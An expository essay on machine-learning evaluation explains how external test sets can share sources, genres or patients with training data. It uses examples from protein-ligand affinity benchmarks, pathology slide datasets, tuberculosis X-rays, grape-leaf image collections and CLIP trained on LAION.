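# External test sets that share domains with the training data

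## What an external test set is meant to show

In machine learning, an external test set comes from a different dataset than the one used to train the model. Researchers use external test sets to find out whether a model still works beyond its developers' own data, and they usually take a good score as evidence that it does. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the external data resemble the training data, which the score doesn't measure.

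Developers normally start with a collection of examples labeled with the right answers, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, or chest X-rays with a diagnosis. They train the model on most of these examples, the training data, and hold back the rest, usually at random. After training, they count how many of the held-back examples the model gets right. These held-back examples form the in-domain test set, which is used to detect overfitting, where a model has fitted accidental patterns in its training examples and does much worse on new ones.

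Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this procedure licenses. Write $n$ for the number of test items, $x_i$ for an item, $y_i$ for its right answer, $f(x_i)$ for the model's answer and $\ell$ for the penalty when the two differ. The measured error is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

People want to know the expected error $R(f)$, the average penalty over unlimited items from the same population. The measured error is a fair estimate of it if the test items played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough, though weaker conditions sometimes suffice. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from measured to expected error the generalization inference. It is the standard inference in the field, but it covers only the population the test items came from.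 If a spam filter does well on held-back mail from one company, that shows only that it can handle more mail from that company.

An external test set is meant to show whether a model works beyond the data collection it was trained on. A different group collected it, perhaps in another country or from other websites, and used its own labelling rules. Suppose a spam filter relies on a quirk of its training data, such as a footer that a company's mail server adds to every message. The external data should lack that quirk, so the filter's score should fall. If the score holds up, people conclude that the model has learned something general.

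That conclusion often appears without qualification. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists scores on designated out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets among the standard metrics, as a "direct measure of capability on unseen distributions". OOD data differ statistically from the training data. But researchers choose which datasets to designate as OOD, and their grounds can be thin. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of whether language models share an "aggression circuit" across languages, sets up its method on one primary dataset and then tries it on four others, which it calls OOD datasets. This usage is normal, but it means only that the method had not been used on these datasets before, which leaves open whether their prompts differ in kind from those in the primary dataset.

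### "External" and "out-of-domain"

A dataset is external if different people collected it separately from the training data, and out-of-domain if its content comes from a different domain. It can be one without the other. If two laboratories scrape the same forum in the same year, each dataset is external to the other, but a model trained on one will encounter little new in the other. A single laboratory with records from ten hospitals can train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, which is unfamiliar to the model even though the same laboratory collected all the records.

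Medical statisticians say that a model has reproducibility if it predicts well for new patients from the population it was built on, and transportability if it predicts well for patients from a different but related population. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, point out that external validation, the medical name for testing on an external set, does not necessarily test transportability. If the patients used to build the model and those used to test it have a very similar case mix, meaning the blend of characteristics and outcomes in each group, the study mostly measures reproducibility. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, likewise define external validation as using a different sample of data, which may come from the same population or from another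 one. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, most external validation studies use data that already existed or were easy to collect locally. Readers therefore can't assume that the investigators looked for data that differed from the training data.

Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, follow an older definition of external validation as an attempt to test performance in a different population, and they match it to what machine-learning researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. Under that definition, a test on near-identical patients seems to be an external validation that failed to test a different population, whereas under the usage of Collins and colleagues it is a good external validation with a modest result.

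I would matter less which convention authors follow if they said what they were testing, and many don't.

Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation. Fifty specified what kind of transfer they were testing or what the validation was for. Another 23 were vague about this, and the remaining 17 only discussed external validation as future work.

### Source, genre and topic

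The word "domain" causes even more confusion. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) complain in *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of question-answering datasets, that researchers often use it for wherever the data came from, without a coherent criterion such as topic, style or genre. The word can mean at least three different things.

A source is the place an item comes from, such as a website, an archive, a hospital or an earlier dataset. Genre is the kind of text or image, such as a news report, a forum post or a sketch. Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, define a text's genre by its communicative purpose and its topic as its subject matter. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, makes the same distinction and gives the example of a company whose recruitment documents, product specifications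 and advertisements may share a topic and much of their vocabulary but belong to three genres.

Genre, source and topic can vary separately in news datasets. Rogers and colleagues describe three question-answering datasets that use news articles. CNN/Daily Mail and NewsQA both draw on CNN, and NLQuAD draws on the BBC. For a model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, NewsQA shares both the genre and a source with the training data, while NLQuAD shares only the genre. Both test sets are external, but neither tests how well the model would perform on forum posts. Topics can vary within all three datasets, since CNN and the BBC both cover elections and football.

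It helps to lay the combinations out for an imaginary model that learned only from CNN news reports about elections.

| Test texts | Source | Genre | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other CNN reports about elections | known | known | known |
| CNN reports about football | known | known | new |
| BBC reports about elections | new | known | known |
| CNN opinion columns about elections | known | new | known |
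| Forum posts about elections | new | new | known |

Another team could have collected any of these five sets, so any of them could be external.

Researchers in different specialities use different columns of that table to define a domain. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, review methods for choosing the proportions of training data for language models, where a domain is often a source. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, define a domain as a topic, so going from travel to history is a change of domain even if the genre stays the same. They contrast this with studies that define domains by how each dataset was created, which would count book reviews and film reviews as separate domains. Two papers can therefore both report good out-of-domain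 results after testing quite different things. It is safest to use "domain" for a set of data with a common source, genre or method of collection, to say each time which one is meant, and to refer to topic as "topic".

Source and genre are hard to separate because texts of the same genre tend to come from the same source. Barrett and colleagues take the recorded source of each text as its correct genre label, because the source is closely tied to the purpose. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, assembled a corpus of six genres and took each from a single source: for example, reviews from Amazon, encyclopedia articles from Wikipedia, and instructions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. This is a sensible way to get a lot of labelled text with little effort. But a classifier trained on such a corpus might learn to recognise Amazon text rather than reviews, and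 testing it on held-back items from the same corpus wouldn't reveal this. Roussinov and Sharoff strip out numbers and punctuation to reduce superficial differences between the sources, which should remove some of the cruder cues, but checking whether the classifier recognises reviews would still require reviews from somewhere other than Amazon.

### Shared items and shared domains

Item overlap means the same or nearly the same items appear in both the training and test data. Domain overlap means the two share sources or genres, whether or not they share items.

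Item overlap is the better-known problem, where a model may remember the answer to a question it has already seen. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, says that no participant should appear in both the training and the evaluation data. The natural remedy is to find and delete the duplicates.

Removing duplicates between two datasets does not remove their domain overlap. If two datasets each sample 10,000 CNN articles, and every article that appears in both is removed from the second, they no longer have any articles in common. But all the remaining articles still come from CNN, with the same house style and the same editors choosing the stories. Similarly, two datasets from one hospital can have no patients in common but still share the same scanners and record-keeping habits. Collins and colleagues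 make this point about random splits in their guide to evaluating prediction models. Authors often call the two halves of a split dataset independent, but this is a misnomer even when no patient appears in both, because both halves come from the same data source.

Domain overlap is fine when the model will be used on those same domains. A spam filter that will only run on one company's mail, for example, should be tested on that company's mail. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that the interpretation of an external result depends on where the model will be used. If the model stays in the population it was built on, poor predictions for unusual patients may be a minor worry, particularly if the hospital can flag such patients. If it moves to a new hospital, it has to predict well for those patients too. The mistake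 is to test on familiar domains and report the result as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Three claims a score might support

A good external score could support any of three claims about a model:

- **New items.** The model works on new items from sources and genres that were in its training data.
- **New sources.** The model works on genres it knows when they come from sources that were absent from its training data.
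- **New genres.** The model works on genres that were absent from its training data.

If a model was trained on CNN reports, unseen CNN reports would test the claim about new items, BBC reports would test the claim about new sources, and forum posts would test the claim about new genres.

The claim about new items is the same generalization inference as before, and an in-domain test set could have supported it more easily. When people speak of out-of-domain generalization, meaning good performance on domains absent from training, they usually have in mind claims about new sources or new genres. These claims need what Freiesleben and Zezulka call an extrapolation inference, which extends a result from one dataset to others. For that, a researcher needs evidence that performance stays stable across the relevant alternatives, and a wider claim makes more alternatives relevant.

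A model that succeeds on new genres will often succeed on new sources too, because a new genre usually brings new sources with it. But this isn't guaranteed. A model could do well on CNN's opinion columns and still do poorly on BBC reports if it depends on an editorial habit found in everything CNN publishes.

A single external set can also mix familiar and unfamiliar sources. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 test items come from sources in the training data, and the model gets 95% of them right but only 60% of the other 100. The overall score is 91.5%, which looks like a strong external result, but 855 of the 915 correct answers come from familiar sources. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object to single summary scores in medicine on similar grounds, since one number combines the model's predictive ability in its original population with the effect of moving to another. A mixed external set can even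 be easier than the in-domain one.

Even a clean test on an unfamiliar domain covers only that domain. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a single external validation as "only a snapshot" of one place, one period and one group of patients. By the same reasoning, good results on BBC reports are some evidence about other publishers, but far from conclusive for all of them.

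To tell which of these claims an external score supports, readers have to examine the data, starting with where each dataset got its items. The accuracy figure isn't enough, because it could be 92% whether the test items were more CNN reports, BBC reports or forum posts.

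## How separate datasets come to share a source

Labelled data are expensive to make but easy to copy, so people often build new datasets from existing ones. Datasets with different names and authors can therefore contain items from the same source. Two teams may independently sample the same public archive. Someone may republish an old dataset under a new name. A standard benchmark may be a small, high-quality subset of the field's usual training database. A team gathering a large training collection may include a dataset that other people use for testing.

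### A benchmark taken out of the training database

Drug discovery is a closely studied example. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Chemists call the attaching molecule a ligand, and its binding affinity is how tightly it holds on. Measuring affinity in the laboratory is slow, so researchers train models to predict it, usually from the three-dimensional structure of the complex, which is the protein with the ligand attached.

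Most of these models are trained on PDBbind, a database that pairs structures from the public Protein Data Bank with measured affinities. Its 2020 version has 19,443 complexes. The usual test is CASF (Comparative Assessment of Scoring Functions), whose 2016 edition has 285. CASF has its own name and protocol, but its complexes are PDBbind's "core set", the part with the clearest structures and the most reliable measurements. Researchers can leave those 285 out of the training data, but a test complex can still closely resemble training complexes, because chemists study the same popular proteins for years, often with slightly altered ligands.

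Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, counted the near-twins. They compared every CASF complex with every PDBbind complex on four measures:

- the TM score, which runs from 0 to 1 and says how well the two protein structures overlay
- the Tanimoto score $T$, also from 0 to 1, which says how chemically similar the two ligands are
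- the distance $d$ between the two ligands' atoms once the proteins lie on top of each other, which shows whether the ligands sit in the same pose
- the difference in affinity, in units of $pK$, where one unit is a tenfold difference in the binding constant

A training complex is too close to a test complex if it meets three conditions at once:

$$\text{TM} > 0.8, \qquad T + (1 - d) > 0.8, \qquad |\Delta pK| \le 1.$$

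The middle condition lets ligands match at a greater distance if they are more chemically similar. Ligands with $T = 1$ match at any distance below 1.2, while ligands with $T = 0.6$ must be within 0.8 of each other. A separate rule removes any training complex that has almost the same ligand as a test complex ($T > 0.9$) and a similar affinity, regardless of the protein.

Comparing structures catches pairs that comparing protein sequences would miss. One test protein shares only 53% of its sequence with a training protein, yet the TM score is 0.93 and the two binding pockets are identical. The filter found nearly 600 close pairs, involving 49% of the CASF complexes.

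The affinity condition is debatable. Graber and colleagues wanted to keep pairs in which a small chemical change greatly alters the affinity, because a model can learn from them. But the filter therefore deletes the neighbours whose labels would have given the right answer and keeps those whose labels would mislead. A test complex may then have worse neighbours than a truly new complex would, so scores after filtering could be somewhat too pessimistic.

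### Looking up the answer

To test how well a model could predict affinity from very similar training complexes alone, Graber and colleagues wrote a predictor that learns nothing about binding. For each CASF complex, it finds the five most similar training complexes and averages their affinity labels. Its predictions correlated with the measured affinities at $R = 0.716$, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. Its error was comparable to that of some published deep-learning models. A second version, which matched complexes by ligand alone, still reached $R = 0.707$.

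After filtering, the two versions fell to 0.653 and 0.625. The near-duplicates had raised the scores, but most of the correlation remained without them. The filtered database still covers many of the same kinds of protein and ligand as CASF, and averaging the labels of loosely similar complexes predicts fairly well. A model trained on the filtered data therefore needs an $R$ above about 0.65 to improve on this baseline.

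The filtered training set, PDBbind CleanSplit, leaves out 711 complexes (about 4% of the training data) that were too similar to a test complex, and another 1,451 that were too similar to other training complexes. Before filtering, nearly half of the training complexes belonged to a cluster of similar ones, so validating a model on a randomly held-out part of the training data would also give inflated scores.

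Graber and colleagues then tried to retrain the leading published models on CleanSplit. This was virtually impossible for most of them, because the developers had not released training code or instructions, or had used private data. Retraining worked for two, Pafnucy and GenScore. Pafnucy, a model from 2018, had a typical error of 1.046 $pK$ units after training on the full 2020 database, the best result by any model on the complete CASF 2016 set. After training on CleanSplit, its error rose to 1.484, not far from the lookup method's 1.648. This means its predictions of the binding constant went from being off by a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. The error of GenScore, a newer model, rose much less, to 1.362.

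The third model was their own, GEMS, and its error rose only from 1.223 to 1.308, with $R = 0.803$. Pafnucy looked clearly better than GEMS on the original data but was clearly worse on CleanSplit. The contaminated benchmark inflated both models' scores and ranked them in the wrong order.

Does GEMS show that a model can hold up without near-twins? I think it mostly does.

Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close neighbour in PDBbind even before filtering. On those 144, training on the smaller CleanSplit instead of the full database lowered GEMS's error from 1.483 to 1.367. Graber and colleagues also deleted the protein from the input. GEMS trained on the full database still predicted affinities with an error of 1.424, a lower error than that of the widely used docking program AutoDock Vina. When GEMS was trained on CleanSplit, deleting the protein raised its error from 1.308 to 1.572.

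They take this as a sign of "genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions", but the results don't support so strong a conclusion. GEMS does use the protein, but even its ligand-only version beat the lookup method. GEMS also did much worse on CleanSplit at first, and reached its final score only after substantial design changes. Rose, Seidel and Langer (2026) point out in *GRIPHIN* that this gave it an advantage over models that had not been tuned for this split. Their own model, with its original settings, scored 0.76 on CleanSplit. When they removed the protein, it scored 0.65, the same as the lookup method.

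### Splitting the database again

CleanSplit keeps CASF as the test set and removes training data that overlaps with it. Li, Guan and colleagues (2023) had earlier re-split the whole database in *Leak Proof PDBBind*. They also noticed that the ligands in CASF's core set are smaller on average than those in the rest of PDBbind, which may make their affinities easier to predict. Removing training data does not fix this problem.

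Li and colleagues' new split, LP-PDBBind, has 11,513 training complexes, 2,422 for validation and 4,860 for testing. No training protein shares more than half of its aligned sequence with a validation or test protein. The limit for ligands is much looser, at a similarity of 0.99, because the same ligand can behave differently with different proteins. They decided against training on older complexes and testing on newer ones. New drugs often target proteins that chemists have studied for years, and chemists try existing drugs on new proteins, so a later date doesn't guarantee an unfamiliar complex.

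Li and colleagues also built a small test set, BDB2020+, from outside PDBbind. They matched affinities added after 2020 to another database, BindingDB, with structures in the Protein Data Bank, which left 115 complexes with exact measurements. The table gives the errors of four models on both test sets, in kilocalories per mole, before and after they retrained the models on the new split.

| Model | LP-PDBBind test, original | LP-PDBBind test, retrained | BDB2020+, original | BDB2020+, retrained |
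|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.72 |

The original versions of the three machine-learning models (all but Vina) were trained on data that included some of the LP-PDBBind test proteins and ligands, so retraining seems to make them worse on that test set, but it makes them better on BDB2020+. The change is most striking for DeepDTA, whose original version had the lowest error of the four models on the LP-PDBBind test set and the highest of the three machine-learning models on BDB2020+.

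Less overlap probably explains only part of the improvement. Vina gained the most, even though it has only six adjustable parameters and can hardly memorise anything. Li and colleagues had also removed unusual ligands and faulty structures from the data, which may have helped all four models.

BDB2020+ isn't fully separate from PDBbind either, since both take their structures from the Protein Data Bank. Its affinities also span a narrower range, which tends to lower errors and correlations, so comparing models before and after retraining is safer than comparing results between the two test sets.

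Rose and colleagues ran their model on all of these tests, retraining it for CleanSplit. It scored $R = 0.80$ on the original CASF split, 0.76 on CleanSplit, 0.50 on LP-PDBBind and 0.38 on BDB2020+. Some of that decline comes from differences between the test sets, such as the narrower range of affinities, but how accurate the model appears still depends heavily on which result a reader sees.

### Two datasets from one archive

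In PDBbind's case, the link between training and test data was public knowledge. Such a link is harder to spot when two groups independently build datasets from the same archive.

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue on glass slides, and several groups now train models to answer written questions about scans of whole slides. These groups need high-quality scans with matching reports that they may freely redistribute. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other public source compares with The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) on all of these counts. Most training collections and most tests draw on it.

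Every TCGA slide has a barcode that identifies the hospital, the patient and the slide, so Zhang and colleagues matched barcodes to check for overlap between eight training collections and four test sets. Of the patients in SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, a question-answering test, 92.3% also appear in the training part of WSI-Bench, and 94.3% appear in another collection, PathGen-1.6M. Within WSI-Bench, 83.1% of the test patients are also in the training part.

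The training and test parts of a third dataset, WSI-VQA, have no patients in common, but every test patient comes from a hospital that also supplied training patients. Laboratories stain and scan tissue in their own ways, and a simple classifier could identify slides from a given hospital using the image features that such models work from. Its AUROC was 0.955 or 0.980, depending on the model that produced the features. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Only one of the eight training collections shared no patients with any of the four test sets, and it still shared about a tenth of the hospitals in three of them.

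How much this inflates scores is less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on patients who were in its training data and patients who weren't. In four subsets of SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, its accuracy was 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points higher on patients from the training data. The largest gap rests on only 14 items from patients outside the training data, and one more correct answer among them would have almost closed it. The subsets also aren't independent, because one of them, a single cancer type, is contained in another. It is plausible that shared patients raise scores, but these results give only a rough guess of how much.

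They also observe that the highest published accuracies occur on the most contaminated tests, though there are exceptions. PathGen-LLaVA, whose training data contain 94.3% of the patients in SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, scores 46.5% on that test, while SlideChat scores 81.2% with no patient overlap. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much overlap affects scores, but it does show that high overlap doesn't guarantee a high score.

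### A test set inside someone else's training data

WSI-VQA keeps its training and test patients separate, but the training part of WSI-Bench contains every patient in the WSI-VQA test set. That test set therefore has no new patients for a model trained on WSI-Bench. Zhang and colleagues found that several teams still reported scores on it as external validation. Whether a test set is independent depends on what the model was trained on, so it can't be determined from the test set's documentation alone.

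*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested four image-and-text models, three medical and one general-purpose, on tuberculosis screening from chest X-rays. One of the test sets was VinDr-CXR, from two Vietnamese hospitals. CheXficient, a model specialised in chest X-rays, had the best AUROC on it, 0.878 against 0.829 for the runner-up. However, CheXficient's developers list VinDr-CXR among its training sources. That doesn't prove that the model saw these particular test images, and Akhtar and colleagues don't claim it did, but they decline to count the result as external validation.

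The study by Akhtar and colleagues also shows how easily a team could train on a test set by accident. The download for TBX11K, a large tuberculosis dataset used for training, includes copies of other datasets. Researchers often use two of these, from Montgomery in the United States and Shenzhen in China, as external tests. Anyone who trained on the whole download would have trained on both. Akhtar and colleagues left the copies out.

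They then looked for overlap in what remained and found no identical files in different datasets. A looser comparison of small greyscale versions of the images flagged 249 pairs as possible duplicates, involving 313 images, including 109 of Shenzhen's 662. No one checked whether these pairs were duplicates, and X-rays of different chests can look much alike at that size.

Removing the flagged images raised the external scores, though it should have lowered them if those images were giving away answers. Akhtar and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on TBX11K five times and averaged the predictions. It scored 0.999 on TBX11K's own validation images and 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery. They then removed every flagged image and trained again. On the images that remained, the score rose from 0.633 to 0.733 for Shenzhen and from 0.627 to 0.678 for Montgomery. The gain was unstable,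 since two of the five training runs got worse on each dataset. Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that suspected overlap always inflates a model's external score. A model can score low despite suspected overlap, and the low score may have another cause.

The choice of comparison patients had a larger effect. Montgomery and Shenzhen contain only tuberculosis cases and normal X-rays, whereas half of the tuberculosis-free patients in TBX11K have some other illness. When Akhtar and colleagues kept the same tuberculosis images but replaced healthy comparison patients with sick ones, the scores of all four image-and-text models fell by 0.075 to 0.306. MedSigLIP's fell the most, from 0.953 to 0.647. On VinDr-CXR, CheXficient scored 0.945 at separating tuberculosis from normal X-rays, but only 0.466, about the same as guessing, at separating it from pneumonia. Two external datasets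 that both use healthy comparison patients can therefore produce similar results that are a poor guide to how a model would perform in a clinic where the patients have coughs.

### The same pictures under a new name

Republishing is probably the simplest way for two datasets to share a source. Someone downloads a public dataset, selects or edits some of the images, and uploads the result with a new title. Researchers later find several datasets on the same subject, train on one, and test on another, believing that the test is external.

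*A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (Canoski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) compared decoded pixels across the public image collections for grape-leaf diseases, which finds identical pictures even if the file names differ. All 4,062 grape images in PlantVillage, a well-known plant-disease dataset, were also in the New Plant Diseases dataset. All 1,598 images in the Grape Leaf Disease Dataset were in both.

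A classifier trained on PlantVillage's grape images then classified every test image correctly in both of the other datasets, which were nominally external test sets. The same classifier got 17% right on GVLiD, a separate collection photographed in vineyards and labelled with the same four categories, where random guessing would get 25%. Models trained on the other datasets in the comparison reached at most 32%. GVLiD is hard but learnable, since a model trained on its own images reached 90%. It is only one dataset, and Canoski and colleagues trained each model once, so the exact figures may not carry over to other vineyards. But the contrast with the perfect scores is too large to be due to chance.

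The result for a fourth dataset, PDR2018, is harder to explain. Only 89 of its 3,167 images, under 3%, are identical to images in PlantVillage, yet the classifier trained on PlantVillage got 99.75% of PDR2018's test images right. Part of the reason could be resized or recompressed copies, which an exact pixel comparison would miss. Or the images may be different but show leaves photographed under similarly controlled conditions. Deleting the 89 shared images would not distinguish between these explanations, and the classifier would still get almost all the remaining test images right.

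## Overlap in style or kind when no item is repeated

The grape-leaf classifier may have done so well on PDR2018 because pictures made in the same way as the training pictures are easy for a model, even when none is repeated. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on the image model CLIP, and their first results suggested that overlap explained little of its success.

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions. It turns each picture and text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training moves each picture's embedding closer to its caption's. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases like "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples for the task.

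Before CLIP, most image classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures, mostly photographs. Several external test sets use ImageNet's classes but contain pictures chosen to look different from ImageNet's. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did poorly on both. CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, did much better. The web has plenty of drawings, so this result doesn't establish that CLIP can recognise objects in styles it never encountered in training, although many people drew that conclusion.

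### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested how much of this success came from training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures. They trained their own copies of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for identical pictures. The closeness of a test picture $t_i$ to a training set $\mathcal{D}$ is then its similarity to its nearest neighbour there:

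$$s_i(\mathcal{D}) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} s(t_i, x).$$

CLIP classified ImageNet-Sketch drawings more accurately when LAION-400M contained similar images. Its accuracy reached 69% for drawings with a near-copy there, but was 35% when the nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.38. About 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training images.

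They then removed every LAION picture $x$ that was closer to some test picture $t_i$ than any ImageNet picture was, so that $s(t_i, x) > s_i(\text{ImageNet})$. After this pruning, LAION was no closer to any test picture than ImageNet was. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers, most of that advantage should have disappeared.

In one study, the training set combined ImageNet's training images with about 200 million pictures from LAION, already thinned of near-duplicates. Removing the 8.3 million pictures that were too similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing the 5.7 million that were too similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Even after pruning, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was well above the roughly 14% expected of a model this accurate on ordinary photographs, judging by ImageNet classifiers.

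Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not be the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that the scale and diversity of LAION had taught it more general features. The experiment supports the first conclusion but cannot establish the second. Suppose a test picture is a pencil drawing of a dog, and its nearest neighbour in ImageNet is a photograph of the same breed. The pruning removes any LAION picture that is closer to the drawing than this photograph is, which probably includes most pencil drawings of similar dogs. A pencil drawing of a horse may be further away and so remain in the training set, where CLIP can still learn from it what pencil drawings look like.

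They did not claim to measure performance on a domain truly absent from training, because that would require sorting all of LAION into drawings and other pictures. They also weren't sure how to separate the two, for example whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

### Sorting photographs from renditions

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts pictures by texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture count as natural, and most of these are photographs. Pictures with flat or simplified texture, such as drawings, paintings and clip art, count as renditions. Mixed and unclear cases go into an ambiguous class.

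One annotator labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the LAION pictures, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

The team used 13,000 of these labels to train domain classifiers, which predict the domain an item comes from, and chose one for photographs and another for renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the pictures it accepted in a validation sample belonged to the right class. At these thresholds, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions. Such strict thresholds are sensible for building a clean training set, since letting in a drawing undermines the experiment, while losing a good photograph does little harm.

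They ran these classifiers on the version of the 2023 study's training data that had been pruned against six test sets at once. At least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, more than 11 million, were renditions. The classifiers could identify about 16 million renditions with the same confidence in the unpruned collection, so the pruning had left most of them in.

Even the 6.4% estimate is probably far too low, because the strict threshold misses so many renditions. With the classifiers' default thresholds, the estimate for the pruned data rises to 11.8%. In the hand-labelled sample of 19,000 pictures from the unpruned collection, which the team describes as random, 4,978 (about 26%) were renditions.

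### Training CLIP without drawings

The team used the classifiers to extract two collections from LAION. LAION-Natural has 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition has 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on three equally large sets that contained renditions. For two of these sets, they replaced 13 or 16 million of the photographs with renditions, and the third was a random sample of LAION.

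They also cleaned the test sets, which contained images of the wrong kind. In the hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images, for example, DomainNet-Painting had 101 photographs, and DomainNet-Real, which is supposed to contain photographs, had 111 renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set (57 million pictures) | Photographs | Renditions |
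|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data, which left only photographs, cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but left accuracy on photographs about the same. Since the model wasn't worse in general, most of what had looked like out-of-domain generalisation came from training on renditions.

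Cleaning the test sets also lowered the photographs-only model's score on renditions. It had scored 22.0% on the original versions, where stray photographs and ambiguous pictures raised its score. The cleaned sets don't seem to be harder overall, because the model with 13 million renditions in its training data scored almost the same on both versions (40.5% and 40.8%).

The remaining 17.8% could be slightly too high. On a separate test sample, the photograph classifier's precision was 95% rather than 98%, so LAION-Natural may still contain a million or more pictures that aren't clearly photographs, some of them renditions. The team also didn't control which objects appear in each collection. If the renditions included more of the test classes, some of the gain from adding them would not be due to style, though accuracy on photographs should then probably have risen too.

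Scale is a more serious limitation. LAION-Natural is about a seventh of the size of LAION-400M, and much smaller than the 2-billion-image dataset used to train the CLIP model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues adapted to build their classifiers. They trained models on subsets of LAION-Natural, from 4 million images up to the full 57 million, and compared each with a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. At every size, the photographs-only model had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the other on most rendition test sets. They expect the same ratio at larger scales, which is plausible because it was steady across the sizes they tested.

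More photographs could still help a model recognise drawings even if the ratio stays constant. If the accuracy of both models rises with scale, a very large photographs-only model could do well on drawings in absolute terms, though much worse than a model that had also learned from drawings.

### What carries over from other styles

An accuracy of 17.8% is low, but random guessing would be right at most 0.5% of the time, because each test set has at least 200 classes. Something learned from photographs therefore carries over to drawings. The team also found that models trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

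The 2023 study left open whether CLIP could learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in six styles. They trained CLIP mostly on photographs of all the classes, added other pictures in various combinations, and kept the size of the training data comparable. They always tested it on the same sketches, from classes set aside for testing.

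| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Those styles, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Those styles, plus sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Those styles, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

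Including clip art and paintings in the training data closed more than two-fifths of the gap in sketch performance between the photographs-only model and the one trained on sketches of the test classes. Performance on a genre absent from the training data can therefore still benefit from related genres that are present, which makes "absent from training" a matter of degree. However, no mixture of other styles was enough for Quickdraw, DomainNet's collection of quick doodles.

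Surprisingly, sketches of other DomainNet classes didn't help at all. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model that sees sketches of only some classes may learn that sketches always belong to those classes, and choose among them when shown a sketch of something else. When they instead trained on sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, so that this shortcut could no longer produce a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. Training images that share a genre with the test set can therefore help a model a great deal or slightly hurt it, depending on which classes they show.

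### Pretrained models in domain-generalisation benchmarks

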